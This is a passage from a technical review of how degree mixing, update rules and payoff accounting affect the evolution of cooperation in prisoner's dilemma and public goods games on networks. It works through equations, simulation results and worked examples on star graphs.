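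To get one number per network, they averaged cooperation over the temptations and weighted each by $T-1$. This rewards persistence, since cooperation at $T=2$ counts 20 times as much as cooperation at $T=1.05$, but other weights gave similar results. The average, $\bar c$, followed a simple equation across all 128 networks:

$$\bar c=0.982-1.088\,\mu+3.006\,\delta .$$

Here $\mu=1/(1+\nu)$ is calculated for the randomised twin, so it falls as the degrees become more unequal. $\delta$ is how much lower the same ratio is in the network itself. It is 0 for the twins and positive for networks in which growth has added correlations. The equation accounts for 97.9% of the variation ($r^2=0.979$).

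For the pair above, $\mu$ is 1/3.8 = 0.263 and $\delta$ is 0.263 − 0.229 = 0.035. The equation gives an average cooperation of 0.70 for the twin and 0.80 for the grown network. If correlations helped only by raising $\nu$, the gain would be 1.088 × 0.035, or about 0.04. The actual coefficient is nearly three times as large, so heterogeneity from the links raises cooperation more than the same amount of heterogeneity from the degrees.

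Devlin and Treloar describe the grown networks as disassortative, meaning that low-degree players tend to have high-degree neighbours, and conclude that these correlations add cooperation to what the degrees alone would support. The comparison with twins is strong evidence that the correlations matter, because the two networks in a pair have the same degrees, but it is weaker evidence about which correlations matter. Growth gives low-degree players better-connected neighbours and also links old hubs to one another, and Santos and colleagues consider the links between hubs to be the cause. The measure $\nu$ mostly reflects the neighbours of low-degree players, because there are too few hubs to have much effect on an average over all players. But links between hubs are also most common in the networks where $\nu$ exceeds its neutral value the most, so the regression may attribute the effect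 of one feature to the other.

The equation must also fail when disassortative mixing is strong enough. With the degrees of the example pair, it predicts 100% cooperation when the average neighbour has about 25 links, and more than 100% beyond that. The grown networks covered only the mild correlations that preferential attachment produces, so they cannot show where the gain stops.

### A peak between the extremes

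Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2010) varied the mixing over a wider range in *Evolutionary Prisoners' Dilemma Game on Scale-Free Networks with Degree-Degree Correlation*. They report "resonance-like behavior", meaning that cooperation peaks at an intermediate value of $r$. They also found that cooperation was proportional to a measure of local heterogeneity. Devlin and Treloar similarly found that the difference between players and their neighbours predicted cooperation better than the spread of degrees alone.

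Liu, Li and colleagues (2009) found in *Prisoner's Dilemma Game on Two Types of Positively Correlated Networks* that positive degree correlation ($r > 0$) could promote or inhibit cooperation, depending on how the network was configured. On both types of network, high-degree players cooperated more often, while low-degree players changed strategy more often, which harmed cooperation.

The most detailed evidence for a peak comes from Nath and colleagues, who varied the links while keeping every player's degree fixed. Instead of $r$, they used the S-metric, which divides the sum $s$ from the formula above by the largest value that any network with the same degrees can have:

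$$\text{S-metric}=\frac{s}{s_{\max}}.$$

Linking hubs to hubs raises $s$, because the product of two large degrees is very large. As *Improving Network Degree Correlation by Degree-preserving Rewiring* (2024) points out, a change in $r$ is equivalent to a change in $s$ when rewiring preserves the degrees. The two measures then rank networks identically, but on different scales. In the example with six hubs of degree 11 and 60 leaves, $s$ ranges from 1,023, when the hubs form three separate pairs, to 2,223, when every hub is linked to every other. The S-metric therefore runs only from 0.46 to 1, while $r$ runs from −0.91 to −0.15. An S-metric of 1 means that the network is as assortative as its degrees allow, which here is still disassortative.

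Nath and colleagues rewired grown networks of 1,024 players, with an average degree of 4, to reach S-metrics from 0.3 to 0.99. They could not go below 0.3 because the lowest possible value depends on the network's size and number of links. Half the players started as cooperators. After 10,000 rounds of the weak prisoner's dilemma, Nath and colleagues averaged the share of cooperators over another 1,000 rounds. Each set of results combined at least 1,000 runs.

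Cooperation was highest at an S-metric of about 0.35 to 0.45 and fell on both sides. This pattern held across temptations, though at mild temptations cooperation was also high over most of the lower part of the scale. The ratio of cooperating hubs to defecting hubs also peaked at an S-metric of 0.4.

In Nath and colleagues' ten-player network, the cooperating hub copied the defecting hub with probability 0.207. That fits two hubs with five neighbours each, where every other player cooperates. At $T=1.01$, the defecting hub earns 5.05 and the cooperating hub earns 4 from its four other neighbours. The difference of 1.05 divided by 5.05 is 0.208.

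The danger is short-lived, however. If one of the defecting hub's neighbours switches to defection, the hub's payoff drops to 4.04 and, provided the cooperating hub's other neighbours still cooperate, the probability falls to 0.008. After a second such loss, the cooperating hub earns more. In their less assortative example, the cooperating hub is also linked to a defecting hub but never adopts defection. Under proportional imitation, this is possible only if the defecting hub earns no more than the cooperating hub. A link between two hubs therefore endangers cooperation only when the defecting hub earns more, which depends on the rest of the network.

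### Assortativity among cooperators

Nath and colleagues also tested the claim that cooperation does better when cooperators are assortative among themselves. At $T=1.31$, assortativity among cooperators, $r_C$, was larger at high S-metrics, where cooperation was low, and cooperation peaked where $r_C$ was lower. They concluded that the share of cooperators may have no real correlation with $r_C$. Assortativity among defectors did not consistently rise with defection either, as it was higher at an S-metric of 0.9 than at 0.99, where defection was most common.

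Part of the rise in $r_C$ would occur whatever the players did. Suppose a network has six players who are all linked to one another and 12 separate pairs. Every link joins players of equal degree, so $r=1$. If any set of players defects and is deleted, the cooperators left in the group of six are still all linked to one another, so every remaining link in the network still joins players of equal degree. As long as at least three of the six and one pair survive, $r_C$ is also 1, whether 30% or 90% of the population cooperates. A network that is assortative to begin with tends to leave an assortative set of cooperators even if strategy is unrelated to position. A fair test would compare $r_C$ with its value after deleting the same number of players at random.

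The result is therefore good evidence that a high $r_C$ doesn't guarantee cooperation, but we can't infer much from it about whether cooperators gain from meeting each other, because that depends on strategy assortment, $a$, which can be high or low for the same $r_C$.

Closed triangles, where two neighbours of a player are also linked to each other, gave a similar result. Triangles around cooperating hubs became steadily more common as the S-metric rose and were most common at 0.99, where cooperation was lowest. Earlier studies found that triangles help cooperation, but Nath and colleagues note that those studies probably changed individual players' degrees.

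### Whether the two findings agree

Devlin and Treloar found that the correlations created by network growth help cooperation, while Nath and colleagues found that cooperation peaks at intermediate mixing and falls at both extremes. The studies used the same game, payoff accounting and copying rule, so their different results come from the networks.

| | Grown networks and their twins | Rewired networks |
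|---|---|---|
| Players | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| Links | about 20,000 or 30,000 | about 2,000 |
| Average degree | 4 or 6 | 4 |
| Comparison | growth against random links | sparse to dense links between hubs |
| Approximate range of $r$ | −0.1 to 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

The last entry is an estimate from the approximate degrees used above for a grown network of 1,024 players. Linking the hubs as densely as those degrees allow gives $s_{\max}\approx180{,}000$. Since $r$ is 0 when $s$ equals $A$, which is 118,000 here, the neutral point lies at an S-metric of 118,000/180,000, or about 0.66. The peak at 0.4 corresponds to an $r$ of about −0.2, and the lowest S-metric, 0.3, to about −0.3. The size of the largest hub varies between grown networks, but changing it from 50 neighbours to 90 moves the neutral point only from 0.66 to 0.68. The $r$ at the peak moves by about 0.06 either way and stays negative.

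On this estimate, the middle of the S-metric's scale is not neutral, and cooperation was highest in networks that were clearly disassortative. Devlin and Treloar's result agrees, since their mildly disassortative networks had more cooperation than neutral ones. They did not test networks as disassortative as those at the bottom of Nath and colleagues' range, so they could not have seen cooperation fall there. Both findings can be right if cooperation rises as mixing moves from neutral to moderately disassortative and then drops when mixing becomes extreme.

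The grown network may lie close to the peak. If a grown network of 1,024 players had the $r$ of −0.089 that Bertotti and Modanese calculated for 10,000 players, its S-metric would be about 0.55. Smaller grown networks have more negative values of $r$, so the true figure is probably nearer to 0.4. Being close to the peak would explain why Rong, Li and Wang found that rewiring a grown network in either direction reduced cooperation at moderate temptations.

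Two effects from the previous section could produce such a peak. More disassortative mixing gives cooperating hubs more low-degree neighbours to lead, but it also removes the links through which they could convert defecting hubs. The first effect would dominate near the neutral point and the second at the disassortative extreme. None of these studies separated the two. Doing so would require changing the links between hubs without changing the number of low-degree players linked to a hub.

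Devlin and Treloar found that their results held in networks as small as 2,000 players, but warned that in very small networks the dynamics become more chaotic and averages such as $\nu$ mean less. Nath and colleagues used networks of 1,000 players. They averaged over 1,000 or more runs, so their result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the peak could still shift in larger networks, partly because the same S-metric corresponds to a different $r$ there.

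### When players come and go

These comparisons all hold the network fixed while the game is played. In *Robustness of cooperation on scale-free networks under continuous topological change*, Ichinose, Tenguishi and Tanizawa (2013) instead replaced one player every round. They used the same game and copying rule, starting from grown networks of 5,000 players with two links per newcomer. After each round of copying, they removed either a random player or the one with the most neighbours. They then added a player with a random strategy, who linked either to random players or preferentially to well-connected ones. They kept the total number of links constant. They discarded the first 10,000 rounds and averaged cooperation over the next 1,000.

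| Player removed | Newcomer links to | Degree mixing that resulted | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Well-connected players | Disassortative | Most robust |
| Most connected | Well-connected players | Disassortative | Fragile |
| Random | Random players | Assortative | Reduced |
| Most connected | Random players | Near neutral | Most fragile |

A grown network left unchanged had more cooperation than any of the four cases. Degree mixing did not predict the outcome across the four, since the most robust case and one of the fragile cases were both disassortative. The cases differed in whether hubs survived, and only random removal with preferential linking kept some very well-connected players. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that degree correlation is a secondary factor when the network keeps changing.

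They explain the survival of hubs by noting that random removal rarely hits one. That is true of any single round, but a given player has only about a 14% chance of surviving 10,000 random removals from a population of 5,000, so most of the original hubs must have disappeared in every case. Preferential linking matters because it creates new hubs to replace them. When both removal and linking were random, the network lost its hubs even though each removal rarely hit one.

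Cooperation did track the variance of the degrees divided by their average. With the average fixed, this ratio is proportional to Devlin and Treloar's $\nu$ for a randomised network with the same degrees, which sets the baseline in their equation. The results from changing networks are what we would expect from that equation if the degrees vary a lot and the correlations only a little.

Ichinose and colleagues contrast their findings with the view that uncorrelated networks are best for cooperation when links are fixed, because their near-neutral case did worst. This contrast is weaker than it appears because the "uncorrelated" network in the earlier work was a grown network with its hubs intact, whereas Ichinose's near-neutral network had lost its hubs to targeted removal. Degrees changed along with mixing in all four cases, so the experiment shows that losing hubs harms cooperation more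 than these shifts in $r$ do. It doesn't measure how a shift in $r$ would affect a changing network that keeps its hubs.

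## How the update rule and payoff accounting change the answer

Most of the evidence so far comes from models in which players add up their payoffs and copy a neighbour who earned more. Under these rules, cooperators can dominate scale-free networks. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* also found this in a two-player public goods game. If players average their payoffs or copy each other by a different rule, hubs can hinder cooperation, and the effect of degree mixing can reverse.

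### What averaging takes away from a hub

In the weak prisoner's dilemma at $T=1.5$, suppose a cooperating hub has ten leaves, nine of which cooperate. With accumulated payoffs, the hub earns 9 and the defecting leaf earns 1.5, so the leaf copies the hub with probability (9 − 1.5)/15 = 0.5 per round. With averaged payoffs, the hub earns 0.9 and the leaf still earns 1.5, so the leaf never copies the hub. The hub picks that leaf in one round out of ten and then copies it with probability (1.5 − 0.9)/1.5 = 0.4.

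More cooperating neighbours would not help the hub, because a cooperator's average payoff cannot exceed 1, while a leaf that exploits a cooperating hub always averages 1.5. The hub can still convert a defector with two neighbours if the other neighbour also defects, because that defector averages only 0.75. Defecting hubs still lower their own payoffs when their neighbours copy them, but cooperating hubs lose most of the influence they gained from high total payoffs.

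Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, simulated networks of 10,000 players. When a player considers copying a neighbour, each of the two plays one game with a random neighbour of its own, and the Fermi rule compares their payoffs. A player's expected payoff from one random game equals its average payoff per game, so hubs gain no advantage from having more neighbours.

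The study used the donation game, the snowdrift game and a coordination game about two rowers, in which rowing together beats drifting but rowing alone is worse than drifting. For each network, it averaged the final share of cooperators over the whole range of cost-to-benefit ratios. In a well-mixed population, this average is 0 in the donation game, 0.61 in the snowdrift game and 0.5 in the coordination game. In all three games, cooperation was highest when every player had the same degree, lower when degrees were moderately unequal, and lowest on scale-free networks. In the donation game, cooperators prevailed roughly when $b/c$ exceeded the average degree minus 1, so with an average degree of 4 the benefit had to be more than about three times the cost.

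Iyer and Killingback then rewired scale-free networks to an $r$ of −0.1, 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The clearly assortative networks had more cooperation than the neutral ones in all three games, though only slightly more in the snowdrift game. With an average degree of 4, the disassortative networks also had slightly more cooperation than the neutral ones. Nath and colleagues, who used accumulated payoffs, found nearly the opposite, with the least cooperation in assortative networks. Iyer and Killingback saw essentially the same dynamics when they replaced the Fermi rule with one that copies only neighbours with higher payoffs, so the difference probably comes from payoff accounting or from the negative $S$ in the donation game.

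They suggest that low-degree players drive the result. A player with few neighbours can easily have mostly cooperators around it, whereas a hub's many neighbours look more like the population as a whole. Assortative mixing groups low-degree players together and keeps them away from hubs that tend to defect. Strategy assortment by degree was not measured in the simulations, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

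Iyer and Killingback also simulated four real networks, where average degree mattered much more than mixing. A coauthorship network in high-energy physics ($r=0.197$) and a map of the internet ($r=-0.216$) have opposite mixing, but players in both average just over five neighbours, and both networks supported appreciable cooperation in the donation game. A coauthorship network in astrophysics has almost the same $r$ as the high-energy physics network but averages 23 neighbours per player, and it supported little cooperation.

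### Meeting times and the critical ratio

Under death-birth updating, a player's rivals for an empty place are its neighbours' other neighbours, two steps away. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) used this rule in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* to find an exact condition for cooperation on any network, assuming weak selection and averaged payoffs.

They place one cooperator at random among $N-1$ defectors and wait until one strategy has taken over. If payoffs had no effect, the cooperator would win with probability $1/N$. Selection favours cooperation when the probability is higher. In the donation game this happens when $b/c$ exceeds a critical ratio,

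$$\left(\frac bc\right)^*=\frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1}.$$

The times $t_n$ measure how likely two players are to have different strategies. Every player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from another, so tracing a strategy back through time is a random walk on the network. Once the walks from two players meet, the players share an ancestor and must have the same strategy. The time $t_n$ is the average number of moves before two walkers meet, when one starts at a player chosen with probability proportional to its degree and the other starts where $n$ random steps from that player end. At each move, one of the two walkers, chosen at random, steps to a random neighbour.

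The formula compares a cooperator with a rival two steps away. The cooperator receives benefits from neighbours one step away, while the rival receives them from neighbours three steps from the cooperator, who are less likely to cooperate. The cooperator's advantage in benefits is therefore $b(t_3-t_1)$. The cooperator always bears the cost, while the rival bears it only when it also cooperates, so the cooperator's disadvantage in costs is $c\,t_2$.

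On a star with very many leaves, let $x$ be the expected meeting time for two walkers that start at the hub and a leaf, and $y$ for two that start at different leaves. From the hub and a leaf, the next move is equally likely to bring the leaf's walker to the hub, where they meet, or to take the hub's walker to a different leaf, so $x=1+y/2$. From two leaves, the next move always brings one walker to the hub, so $y=1+x$. These equations give $x=3$ and $y=4$. A walk of one or three steps always ends at a leaf if it starts at the hub, and at the hub if it starts at a leaf, so $t_1=t_3=3$. A two-step walk leads from the hub back to itself, or from a leaf to another leaf, so $t_2=(0+4)/2=2$. The denominator $t_3-t_1$ is therefore zero, and no benefit is large enough for selection to favor cooperation.

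On a star graph with death-birth updating, the hub always replaces a leaf that dies, whatever the payoffs. Payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it. All leaves receive the same benefit from the hub, so a cooperating leaf always earns $c$ less than a defecting one.

If two such stars, each with $n$ leaves, are joined by a link between their hubs, a walker leaving a hub crosses to the other star with probability about $1/n$. Two walkers in different stars need about $2n$ moves to meet, because only half of all moves start from a hub. Each departure from a hub therefore adds $(1/n)\times2n=2$ to the expected meeting time. The equations become $x=1+y/2+1$ and $y=1+x$, so $x=5$ and $y=6$.

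| Large stars | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | $t_3$ | Critical $b/c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 3 | 2 | 3 | none |
| Two stars joined at the hubs | 6 | 5 | 8 | 5/2 |

The entries for the joined stars come from counting how often a walk leaves a hub. For $t_1$, a walk from a hub gives 5 + 2 and a walk from a leaf gives 5, which average 6. For $t_2$, a walk from a hub gives 0 + 2 and a walk from a leaf gives 6 + 2. For $t_3$, a walk from a hub leaves a hub twice and gives 5 + 4, while a walk from a leaf does so once and gives 5 + 2.

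Linking the hubs creates competition that doesn't occur in a single star. Suppose one star of ten leaves is all cooperators and the other all defectors, with $b=3$ and $c=1$. When the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub competes to replace it with an average payoff of 3 × 10/11 − 1 = 1.73, against leaves that earn nothing. When the cooperating hub dies, the defecting hub competes with a payoff of 3/11 = 0.27, against leaves that earn 2. Cooperators have the advantage in both cases, and they need a benefit-to-cost ratio as high as 5/2 only because cooperating leaves are still at a disadvantage within each star.

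Allen and colleagues found that the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 3 if the stars are joined through leaves, and $(3m-1)/(2m-2)$ if $m$ stars have all their hubs linked to one another. The second ratio is 2 for three stars and approaches 3/2 as $m$ grows, which is below the average degree of 2. The links between hubs can be very weak without changing the ratio. If a random walker crosses between stars a tenth as often, walkers in different stars take ten times as long to meet, and the two changes cancel.

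These networks are all strongly disassortative. For any fixed number of stars, $r$ approaches −1 as leaves are added, yet the critical ratio ranges from infinity down towards 3/2. The example therefore shows the effect of links between hubs, which barely change $r$ here, rather than the effect of $r$ itself. It also differs from rewiring, because each hub gains a link without losing a leaf.

Payoff accounting changes the size of the effect. Allen and colleagues show that the same meeting times give the critical ratio for accumulated payoffs. For two joined stars with ten leaves each, the ratio is 2.67 with averaged payoffs and 1.62 with accumulated payoffs. As leaves are added, the averaged ratio approaches 5/2 and the accumulated ratio approaches 1, at which any cooperation that produces a net benefit can spread. A hub whose leaves all cooperate accumulates a payoff proportional to its size,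 which gives it a large advantage in competing for the other hub's place. A single star does not favor cooperation under either accounting, because its hub never competes for a place.

Hubs are influential under death-birth updating even when payoffs have no effect, because many players can copy them. With ten leaves per star, a hub's strategy has a 26% probability of taking over by chance, compared with 2.4% for a leaf's. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) makes this influence explicit in a more general model. It weights each player by influence when calculating the starting share of cooperators, and again derives the critical ratio from meeting times.

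### Does the degree of the neighbours set the threshold?

If every player has the same degree $k$ and the population is large, cooperation is favoured when the benefit-to-cost ratio $b/c$ exceeds $k$. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, argued that when degrees vary, the threshold is the mean degree of a player's neighbours, $\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$, rather than the mean degree of all players. When a player dies, its neighbours compete for its place, and they have $\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$ links on average. A cooperating competitor has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defecting one, which adds $b$ to its payoff. Because payoffs are summed over links, it also bears a cost $c$ for each of its neighbours, or $c\,\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$ on average. Cooperation is therefore favoured when $b>c\,\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$.

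Konno concluded that hubs hinder cooperation under these rules, and that cooperation is impossible on an infinitely large scale-free network, where $\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$ is infinite. The simulations that support the condition cover only networks with mildly unequal degrees. They used 600 or 700 players on random networks, where $\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$ is just one more than the mean degree, and on "scale-free" networks with a degree exponent of 7.5, which is well above the usual 2 to 3 and produces few large hubs.

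The derivation assumes a network without degree correlations. If the condition also held for networks with them, disassortative mixing would hinder cooperation, because it raises $\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$. Yang and Ghim (2016), in *Selection of Cooperation in Spatially Structured Populations*, reported the opposite for a death-birth process with weak selection, where disassortative mixing significantly promoted the takeover by cooperators and assortative mixing suppressed it. Their work is a conference talk, and its abstract gives no critical ratios.

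The joined stars are evidence against extending Konno's condition. With ten leaves per star, the mean degree of a neighbour, $\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$, is 10.2, but with accumulated payoffs, which Konno also uses, the true critical ratio is 1.62. As leaves are added, $\langle k_{\text{nn}}\rangle$ grows without limit while the ratio falls towards 1.

The exact formula can show whether mixing matters when the degrees stay fixed, which two stars cannot. Allen and colleagues show that on large networks with a suitable local structure the critical ratio is $1/\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is a weighted average of the players' return chances. A player's return chance is the probability that a randomly chosen neighbour, choosing at random among its own neighbours, picks the player back. If all of a player's neighbours have degree 3, the return chance is 1/3. The average gives more weight to well-connected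 players, and to players for whom a random walk starting at the player takes longer to meet one starting at a neighbour.

Suppose three quarters of the players have three neighbours and one quarter have nine, so each group has half of all link ends. In a fully disassortative network, every link joins a player of degree 3 to one of degree 9. The return chance is then 1/9 for players of degree 3 and 1/3 for players of degree 9. Because every link joins the same two kinds of player, the meeting times are equal and both kinds have equal weight in the average. The average is 2/9, so the critical ratio is 4.5.

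In a strongly assortative network, almost every link joins players of equal degree, with just enough links between the groups to connect them. The return chance is 1/3 for players of degree 3 and 1/9 for players of degree 9. Two walkers who start on neighbouring players soon meet with probability 1/2 if those players have degree 3 and 1/8 if they have degree 9. Otherwise they take a very long time to meet. The weights are the probabilities of not meeting soon, 1/2 and 7/8, so the players of degree 9 count for more. The weighted average of the return chances is 0.192, and the critical ratio is its reciprocal, 5.2.

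| Same degrees, large random network | Fully disassortative | Strongly assortative |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | −1 | close to 1 |
| Mean degree | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean degree of neighbours | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Critical $b/c$, averaged payoffs | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Critical $b/c$, accumulated payoffs | 4.25 | 6.8 |

Ranking the two networks by the mean degree of neighbours gives the wrong order. The exact calculation matches Yang and Ghim's finding that assortative mixing makes cooperation harder under death-birth updating, and the gap between the networks is wider when payoffs accumulate. Konno's condition may still hold on the uncorrelated networks for which it was derived, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of mixing.

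More disassortative networks are not always better for cooperation, though. Allen and colleagues computed the critical ratio for every connected network of up to seven players and point out that two trees with the same degrees, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, have different ratios. If the best-connected player is linked to one leaf and to both players of degree 2, $r$ is −1/3 and the critical ratio is 3.02. If it is linked to two leaves and to one end of a chain of three players, $r$ is −2/3 and the ratio is 3.11, which is slightly worse for cooperation. In populations this small, walkers meet soon wherever they start, so the argument from large networks no longer applies.

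Allen and colleagues also computed critical ratios for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Selection could favour cooperation at some ratio on 71% of them. On the rest it never could, and where the critical ratio was negative, selection could favour spite, meaning paying a cost to harm a neighbour. The mean degree of neighbours predicted the critical ratio reasonably well on many networks, but the critical ratio still varied widely among networks with the same mean neighbour degree.

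A lower critical ratio also does not guarantee that cooperators win more often. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two unequal networks of 50 players under death-birth updating and concludes that the ratio does not fully determine cooperators' chances. The ratio marks the point at which selection begins to help cooperators, and a network with a higher critical ratio can still give them a better chance of winning beyond that point.

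### Hubs that change strategy less often

Death-birth updating gives every player the same chance of being replaced, so a cooperating hub has to survive many updates while its neighbours slowly follow it. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) let players update at different rates. They kept averaged payoffs and weak selection, and compared a lattice, small-world networks (mostly local links with a few shortcuts), random networks and scale-free networks, each with about 100 players and an average degree of 6.

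When all players updated at the same rate, the critical ratio was highest on the scale-free network and lowest on the lattice. When each player's rate was one divided by its degree, the order reversed, and the ratio on the scale-free network could fall below the average degree. Making the rate fall more steeply with degree strengthened the effect. When hubs updated more often than other players, the critical ratio on the scale-free network was even higher than under equal rates.

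On the joined stars, with ten leaves per star and averaged payoffs, the critical ratio is 2.67 when everyone updates equally often. It drops to 1.28 when each player's update rate is one divided by its degree, and it approaches 1 as leaves are added. Meng and colleagues describe how cooperation usually takes over such a network, reaching one hub, then that hub's leaves, then the other hub, and finally the remaining leaves. A hub that copies a single defecting leaf too early interrupts this process. If a cooperating hub updates slowly, its leaves have time to copy it, so it soon has cooperating neighbours and a high payoff. Hubs were similarly protected under proportional imitation, where they switched far more slowly than their leaves.

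Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, made hubs rely more on their own information instead of updating more slowly. When a player updates, it gives some weight to its own strategy and payoff and may consult only some of its neighbours. If that weight is zero and the player consults all its neighbours, the rule is death-birth updating. Self-reliance normally harms cooperation, because it makes a player compete directly with its neighbours, who profit from its donations. On a network of 100 players with five neighbours each, Wang's formula gives a critical ratio of 5.4 for death-birth updating, 8.4 if everyone gives their own information a weight of 0.2, and 10.3 if everyone also consults only two neighbours.

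On scale-free networks, cooperation was easier when hubs gave more weight to their own information than low-degree players did, and harder when low-degree players gave it more weight, compared with when all players gave it the same weight. This held only when the average weight was high enough; at low average weights, the opposite pattern did slightly better. On two small stars joined through their leaves, increasing the hubs' weight first raised the critical ratio and then lowered it, sometimes below its value when hubs ignored their own information. Consulting more neighbours also helped cooperation most when hubs did it.

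Wang looked for the same pattern among programmers on GitHub, in a network of 464,853 users and almost two million links. The hubs were the 5% of users with the most collaborators. A hub counted as firm if it behaved consistently across projects and often rejected outsiders' contributions, and cooperation meant work on projects that other people owned. The average cooperation rate was 0.544 around hubs that were firm and had recently looked at their collaborators' work, compared with 0.327 around hubs that were not firm and had not looked. Firmness remained a predictor after controls for the hub's number of collaborators, its recent activity and the account that owned the projects, but looking at others' work did not. The behavioural data are observational and cover a single day in February 2025. Selective maintainers may attract productive collaborators, which would produce the same pattern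 without any copying.

### Ties of unequal strength

All of these networks treat a link as either present or absent. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, let links differ in strength, which sets how often two players interact and how likely one is to copy the other. They used death-birth updating with averaged payoffs and derived an approximate critical ratio for any such network. When all links are equally strong, their condition reduces to

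$$\left(\frac bc\right)^*\approx\frac{N-2\eta}{N/\langle k\rangle-2\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle^2},$$

where $\langle k\rangle$ is the average degree and $\langle k^2\rangle$ the average squared degree, so $\eta$ is 1 when all degrees are equal and grows with inequality. For 100 players with an average degree of 4, the formula gives 4.3 when degrees are equal and 4.6 at $\eta=2.07$, the value for one of the scale-free networks they simulated. Hubs therefore hinder cooperation, but only modestly. Konno's condition would put the ratio for that scale-free network at 8.3.

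The formula uses only the degrees in a network, not who is linked to whom, so it predicts that degree mixing has no effect. This follows from the approximation, which treats neighbours' strategies as independent. The formula correctly gives an infinite ratio for a star, but for the joined stars with ten leaves each it gives 3.1, while the exact value is 2.67. Any effect of mixing under death-birth updating is in the difference between the approximate and exact values. Wang, Yi and colleagues found that these values were within about 5% of each other on networks with an average degree of 4, except on very small ones, which suggests that mixing usually matters less than average degree under these rules.

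Changing the link strengths had a much larger effect. With equal strengths, cooperation was hardest on the scale-free network and easiest on the network where all players had the same degree. The order reversed when each link's strength was proportional to $1/(k_ik_j)$, the inverse of the product of the two players' degrees. A link between two players with two neighbours each is then 625 times as strong as a link between two hubs with 50 neighbours each.

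They also applied their formulas to 30,517 artificial networks of 100 players and to 13 real ones. The share of artificial networks on which cooperation could be favoured in the donation game rose from 79% to 87%. The critical ratio fell on all 13 real networks, which included friendship, email and coauthorship networks. On a well-known network of 34 karate club members, it fell from 7.35 to 3.68.

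The change was larger in the public goods game, where each player hosts a group made up of itself and its neighbours. The threshold is the smallest multiplication factor $M$ at which selection favours cooperation. A network counts as favourable if its threshold is below the average group size, above which contributing would raise a player's own payoff even without a network. The share of favourable networks rose from 42% to 76%, and the threshold again fell on all 13 real networks. The group results depend on further approximations, but simulations on scale-free networks with an average degree of 4 also showed lower thresholds, with the largest reductions where degrees were most unequal.

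In the karate club, links between two low-degree players were the most likely to become links between two cooperators, while links between hubs rarely did. Stronger links between low-degree players amplified this pattern. The finding fits Iyer and Killingback's conjecture that low-degree players sustain cooperation when hubs have no payoff advantage. Rewiring with fixed degrees is a limited test of this conjecture because it adds or removes both kinds of link together. Changing link strengths instead weakens the links between hubs while strengthening those between low-degree players.

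### When the game itself varies

The result that cooperation is impossible on a star also depends on the game. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, kept death-birth updating and averaged payoffs but let each pair of players switch at random between the donation game and the snowdrift game. Any positive chance of playing the snowdrift game made the critical benefit-to-cost ratio on a star finite. In the donation game, a cooperating leaf earns less than a defecting leaf whatever the hub does. In the snowdrift game, a cooperating leaf earns $b-c$ from a defecting hub while a defecting leaf earns nothing, so cooperating leaves win some of the contests to replace the hub.

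The mixture also changed the outcome when every player is linked to every other. The critical ratio for the donation game alone is $-(N-1)$, so selection can favour spite but never cooperation. Adding the snowdrift game makes cooperation possible if the chance of playing the donation game is below $(2N-4)/(2N-1)$, which is 0.84 for ten players. Just below that threshold, cooperation requires a very large benefit. In this model, a modest share of snowdrift games can also let selection favour cooperation on a star, as linking it to a second star does in the donation game.

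## Public goods games in overlapping groups

In a two-player game on a network, each link is a separate game. In a public goods game, the links also determine who plays in which group and how large each group is. Degree mixing therefore affects both a player's cost of cooperating and whom that player can influence.

### One group for every player

In the usual networked version, each player hosts a game for itself and all its neighbours. A player with $k$ neighbours joins $k+1$ groups, its own and one for each neighbour, and plays the same strategy in all of them. Let $G_j$ be the group that player $j$ hosts, which has $k_j+1$ members. Let $s_l$ be 1 if player $l$ cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let $c_l$ be what player $l$ pays into each of its groups when it cooperates. The accumulated payoff of player $i$ is then

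$$\Pi_i=\sum_{j\in G_i}\frac{M}{k_j+1}\sum_{l\in G_j}s_l\,c_l-(k_i+1)\,s_i\,c_i .$$

The outer sum runs over the hosts of the groups that player $i$ joins, who are player $i$ and its neighbours.

Marta Santos (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action in Structured Populations*, compares two rules for the cost of cooperating that she introduced with Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco in 2008. Under a fixed cost per game, $c_l=1$, a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours spends 51 and a cooperating leaf spends 2. Under a fixed cost per player, $c_l=1/(k_l+1)$, where $k_l$ is the player's number of neighbours, every cooperator spends 1. Pacheco (2009), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action*, associates the first rule with unlimited resources and the second with limited ones, and expects real situations to fall in between.

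A player's payoff depends on players two steps away because it shares in what its neighbours' groups produce. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line, $M=1.5$, and only C cooperates, contributing 1 to each game it plays. C contributes to its own group, which contains B and C, and to B's group, which contains all three. A receives 0.5 from C although they have no link, B receives 1.25, and C ends with 1.25 − 2 = −0.75. In two-player games between neighbours, A would get nothing from C.

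These indirect connections can erase differences between networks. In the prisoner's dilemma, grids with many closed triangles and grids without them respond differently to copying noise. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013) report in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* that this difference disappears in the public goods game, because sharing a group connects players who are not neighbours.

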